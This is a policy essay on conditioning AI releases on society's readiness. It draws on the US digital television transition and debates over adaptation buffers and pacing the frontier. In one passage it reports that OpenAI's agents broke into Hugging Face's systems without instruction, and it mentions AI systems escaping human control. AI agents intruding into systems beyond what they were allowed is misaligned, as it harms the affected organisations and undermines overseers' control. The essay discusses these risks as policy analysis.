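A readiness test has to specify which threat it covers, because one tool can pose several. A regulator could use these indicators to assess readiness for phone fraud, but fake recordings of politicians need a separate test.

Both indicators are leading, so the gate also needs a lagging indicator to trigger a reversal. Clerks may pass every test call and still lose money to a trick the testers hadn't thought of.

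A developer can go back a step only while it runs the model on its own servers. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so step 3 should have a much stricter test and no latest date.

The thresholds should come from an estimate of harm. At a bank with a million phone customers, a threshold of 1% leaves up to 10,000 accounts open to a cloned voice. Whether that is tolerable depends on how quickly thieves would find those accounts and how much they would take. Without such an estimate, the threshold is a guess, and Australia's readiness figures had the same baseline problem.

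### Five units of benefit, eight of harm

Suppose a model would bring 5 units of benefit a month and, in an unprepared society, 8 units of harm. Each month of preparation cuts the harm by 1, whether or not the model is out:

| Months of preparation | Benefit per month | Harm per month | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
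| 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The gate should open in month 4, when benefit first exceeds harm. An immediate release would lose 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units before then. Keeping the gate shut until harm reached zero, in month 8, would give up 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of net benefit, which is worse than having no gate.

If a rival releases an equally capable model in month 2, the harm occurs whatever the first developer does, and society loses 1 unit that month before it breaks even. The gate has still saved 5 of the 6 units, because the first two months would have been the worst. From then on, keeping it shut protects almost nobody, so the developer's decision should depend on what its own model would add. If that is 2 units of benefit and 1 of harm, the developer should release the model.

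The rule has to specify in advance what happens if a rival releases something similar. Without such a provision, the developer will decide under commercial pressure. If a rival's release automatically allows the developer to release too, the least careful company sets the date for everyone. It would be better for the regulator to recalculate the added harm and benefit within, say, two weeks.

In a separate case, no rival appears but preparation stalls after two months, perhaps because the banks have run out of money for it. Harm stays at 6, a release would lose 1 unit a month, and the gate stays shut indefinitely. People go without 5 units of benefit a month because the banks have not done two more months of work. Setting a latest release date can get the banks to resume preparing. If they resume at the end of month 6, harm falls to 4 two months later. The date doesn't reduce harm by itself,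 so opening the gate in month 12 without further preparation would still lose 1 unit a month.

Real regulators would not have such tidy numbers. Benefits and harms also fall on different people, and one patient regaining her voice does not compensate a pensioner who loses his savings. The method suits frequent, moderate harms best. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, there may be no monthly losses to trigger a reversal before it happens.

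### The 85% test for digital television

In the 1990s the American government wanted television stations to switch from analog to digital broadcasting, which needs less of the radio spectrum. It planned to auction some of the freed channels and give others to police and fire services. But old sets couldn't receive digital signals, so an early switch would have left their owners with blank screens. The government therefore gave each station a second channel, and the stations broadcast in both forms.

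The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set analog television licences to end on 31 December 2006, with exceptions described in *Digital Television*, a report for Congress (Kruger, 2005). A station could keep its licence if 15% or more of the households in its market had neither a digital cable or satellite subscription nor a digital set or converter. It could also get an extension if converters were not generally available, or if a station in its market affiliated with one of the four big networks was not yet broadcasting digitally.

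By August 2005 about 90% of stations were sending digital signals, but only about 13% of households had a digital television. The country would have seemed nearly ready if the indicator had measured only broadcasters. Kruger notes that colour television had taken roughly 25 years to reach 85% of homes. TVWeek reported that Kenneth Ferree, who ran the Media Bureau at the FCC, the telecoms regulator, told reporters of the 85% mark, "My kids will have died by the time this happens."

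Ferree proposed a different count (Senate Commerce Committee, *Completing the Digital Television Transition*, 2004). From January 2009, cable companies would receive the digital signal and convert it for customers with old sets. All cable households, almost 70% of the total, would then count as ready. Ferree expected that adding satellite customers and owners of digital sets would bring the share of ready households above 85% almost everywhere on the same day.

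The broadcasters objected in a letter to the FCC. According to Broadcasting & Cable's *Broadcasters Counter Ferree TV*, they argued that Congress had wanted the public to have digital services, and that a family watching a converted picture on an old set did not have them. They also said that cable customers would lose their reason to buy a digital set.

Ferree counted the people who would still have a picture after the switch-off, while the broadcasters wanted to count those who had the new technology. Ferree's count was the better measure of harm from a switch-off, but it brought the expected date forward by decades, largely by changing who counted toward the test. The broadcasters also had an interest, because they kept both channels until their market passed the test.

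The U.S. Congress dropped the 85% goal, which was "viewed as not likely to be reached" by 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The *Digital Television Transition and Public Safety Act of 2005* replaced the old date with a "firm deadline" of 17 February 2009. The government also offered each household up to two $40 coupons towards converters.

The firm deadline moved as well. In early January 2009 the coupon programme reached its spending limit, and its waiting list grew to more than 4.2 million requests, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Gomez, the acting official in charge of the programme, later told Congress that 6.5 million households had been unprepared a month before the switch. Opponents of a delay argued that a new date would confuse people who had heard the old one for years and would cost the stations money. On 11 February, six days before the deadline, the president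 signed a law that moved it to 12 June.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* gives the research firm Nielsen's figures for those months:

| Date | Households completely unready |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | 9.6% |
| January 2009 | 5.7% |
| 1 February 2009 | 5.1% |
| 15 February 2009 | 4.4% |
| 26 April 2009 | 3.1% |
| 7 June 2009 | 2.5% |

Congress postponed the switch to digital television when only about 5% of households were unready, although the 1997 law had allowed almost 15%, which would have been nearly 17 million homes. The comparison is rough because the law applied market by market. Legislators may accept a threshold nine years ahead that seems too risky to those who must answer to voters when the date arrives.

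The fixed date seems to have helped people prepare. The unready share fell by 0.7 percentage points in the first half of February, more than in the six weeks before 7 June. Some of that difference must be because the households still unready by June were the hardest to reach.

The switch in June went fairly smoothly, but the FCC's help line received more than 900,000 calls in about a week. On 14 June, 28% of callers needed help setting up a converter and 26% had trouble receiving a particular station. Many of these people had presumably been counted as ready because they owned a converter.

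The best rule for television would probably have been a fixed date that could be postponed once if a measure of readiness fell short. Congress ended up with more or less that rule after twelve years, by improvising.

### How long a gate can stay shut

Congress could delay the end of American analog television without a foreign company switching it off first. An AI developer doesn't have that control over timing, because others will soon build something similar. Toner bases her idea of the adaptation buffer on this fact in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

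Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The frontier is the most capable models at any time, which keep getting more expensive to train. A fixed level might be the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching that level may at first take a world-class computing cluster, but a good gaming chip is often enough within a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep such a capability from everyone forever would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

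She therefore treats the time between the first model with a capability and the capability's wide availability as a limited period to prepare. People can lengthen it by delaying wide availability with modest restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, or by using better forecasts to start preparing earlier. Developers already run "uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and a worrying result is a reason to begin preparing before criminals have the tool.

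The length of the buffer depends on how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones. The Singapore Consensus put the gap at 3 to 12 months, and OpenAI's president put it at a few months for hacking ability. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, write that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months", though they assert this rather than measure it. These estimates cover different things, so the gap for any one capability could be longer or shorter than all of them.

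In the invented example, society needs four months to prepare. If downloadable models are three months behind, delaying release can't give society enough time, because others will have the capability after three months anyway. If testers spot the capability two months before the model is finished, and preparation starts then, society has five months. Early warning may therefore help more than a stricter threshold.

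Toner does not promise the buffer will be long enough. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or somebody could find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any warning.

### What people learn only from exposure

A more basic difficulty with a readiness test is that some preparation can't happen before the release. BitMind could not train its detector on a new generator's videos until the generator had made some. Spam filters learn from the messages that users report. Universities began to secure their assessments after students already had chatbots.

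Suppose that in the invented example people can do only two months' worth of preparation before release, and the rest requires contact with the tool. Harm then stays at 6, so the tool is never released, and society never gets the experience that would reduce the harm.

OpenAI's case for what it calls iterative deployment starts from this problem. If a company releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, people and institutions can adjust while the stakes are still fairly low. The company also learns from real use what its own tests missed. The release of GPT-2 in four sizes was an early version of the idea. The argument is a good one when the harms are small and reversible at first, as with clumsy AI essays.

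The objection to releasing models step by step is that people are harmed while society learns. Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 exposed gaps in British and European law, but they harmed women who had not agreed to take part in a test. Exposing a weakness also doesn't guarantee that others will learn from it. More than a year after the journalist's break-in at Lloyds, Bank of Ireland was planning to introduce voice authentication. If new models arrive faster than people can adjust to the previous ones, releasing them step by step gives little protection.

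A limited release can partly solve the problem of stalled preparation. In the stalled example, where harm is at 6 units, releasing the capability to a tenth of users brings 0.5 units of benefit and 0.6 of harm in the first month, a net loss of 0.1 instead of the 1 from a full release. If this gives people enough contact with the capability for preparation to resume at its old pace, the full release can follow two months later.

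Similarly, in the switch to digital television, hundreds of stations went ahead on the original date in February 2009, which many people saw as a dress rehearsal. In markets where all the stations of the four big networks wanted to end their analog signals, the FCC required at least one to keep broadcasting local news and emergency information in analog. The day after the February switch, over 32% of calls to the help line were about reception and other technical problems. The FCC then had almost four months before most of the big-city stations switched.

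The people in a limited release of an AI tool may not resemble those who use it later. Fraud victims are rarely among the customers who signed up for the trial, so they should get compensation from a fund the developer contributes to. A bank may also not change its procedures for a tool that only a thousand people have.

Drills such as Czybik and colleagues' phishing experiment can replace some of the exposure. A developer could lend a regulator its unreleased model to run them, and staff who clicked would suffer only slight embarrassment.

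### Gaming, vetoes and blame

If a product's release date depends on a number, people have a reason to change the number without improving any defence. A bank could drop voice authentication, for example, but replace it with something weaker. The best protection is to measure results, such as whether testers can move money with a cloned voice when they give no warning and use new tricks each year. Regulators should also set the definitions before anyone knows the scores. Ferree's new count was defensible, but it would have been more convincing if it had been proposed in 1997 instead of 2004.

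Developers should not grade their own readiness tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of his company's safety reports in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

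Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. That could work well for checking a model's safeguards, but an evaluator in Anthropic's offices can't see whether a hospital has installed its patches. Banks, hospitals and phone companies hold the data on readiness, so a public body would have to collect it. Public bodies have interests too, as in 2004, when the government that was counting digital households also wanted to auction the channels.

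A society can pass the test on average while some groups are badly exposed. In June 2009, 2.5% of American households were completely unready for digital television, but the figure was 5.1% among African-American households, 4.3% among Hispanic ones and 1.9% among white ones. The test can require every group to pass separately. The slowest group can then delay the release for everyone, which is tolerable only if that group gets extra help. Congress set aside $90 million in 2009 for education and outreach to vulnerable people, which was small compared with the value of the channels.

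Institutions that refuse to change could delay a release for years. Representative Jane Harman told the Senate hearing in 2004 that 75 stations, about 5% of the total, were occupying channels that Congress had promised to emergency services, which left police and firefighters without those channels in areas where 54% of the population lived. She blamed the broadcasters' intransigence. The broadcasters declined to testify that day, but elsewhere they made the fair point that an early switch would cut off poorer viewers who relied on an aerial.

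A final deadline weakens such a veto, as one eventually did for television. If a bank that still accepts voiceprints had to refund every customer who lost money as a result, it would also have a reason to stop, and its customers would be protected until it did.

The last risk is that companies will use a passed test as an excuse. Once a regulator has declared the public ready for cloned voices, a bank may tell a defrauded customer that she should have known to call back, and the developer may say that society accepted the risk. To prevent this, the law should state that releasing the capability after a passed test does not change who pays for the harm. Amodei takes this view of AI regulation in general. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*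 and strongly agrees with.

### Resilience, buffers and pacing

Kapoor and Narayanan would focus mostly on resilience rather than on deciding who may release what. They are wary of government action that responds to harm nobody has yet observed, burdens toolmakers instead of criminals, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A readiness gate raises the first two concerns but can avoid the third if a legislature sets the rules.

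Their main practical argument is that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. If one cheap new way to train models gets past it, a society that has neglected its defences will be poorly protected. They point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding certain software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely. They admit that earlier changes of this sort were painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now, and that short restrictions can give defenders useful time.

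The weak point in their position, which they discuss openly, is that resilience needs many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together, and the American government is not good at this. A gate would not solve that problem, but its indicators would show which agencies and firms had not done their part, and a date would put some pressure on them.

Toner is closer to them than to those who want lasting restrictions, though she gives more weight to the time a delay can provide. A readiness test with a latest release date fits her argument quite well. But she limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies can adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

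That second danger is a large part of what worries Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants companies to slow the rate at which models improve, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Most of that time would go to making models safe, but he says the public also needs time to deliberate. OpenAI's Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

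In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would bar companies from using a much stronger new model for AI research during its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try this for 14 days. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

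Several critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates from his group's model that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks, if companies kept it up throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

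In Toner's terms, pacing targets the frontier, unlike a readiness gate, which targets a fixed capability. Pacing gives people fewer new capabilities to cope with each year, but does little about the ones already spreading. It can even shorten the adaptation buffer, which is the time society has between the first warning and the wide release. If the leading company reaches a capability two months later and the makers of downloadable models don't slow down, the buffer is two months shorter. Pacing helps with preparation mainly if the followers slow down too.

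Amodei's five principles put conditions on the model and the company, but none makes a release wait for society to be ready. He describes pacing as giving companies time "to align and safeguard their models". The principle closest to a readiness condition is his proposal, which Lifland quotes, that governments should be able to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". An agency with that power could consider society's defences, since a voice-cloning model is less dangerous where no bank accepts a voiceprint. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

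The European Union's duty to mark synthetic content has no readiness condition either. It began on fixed dates in 2026, whether or not platforms could show the labels.
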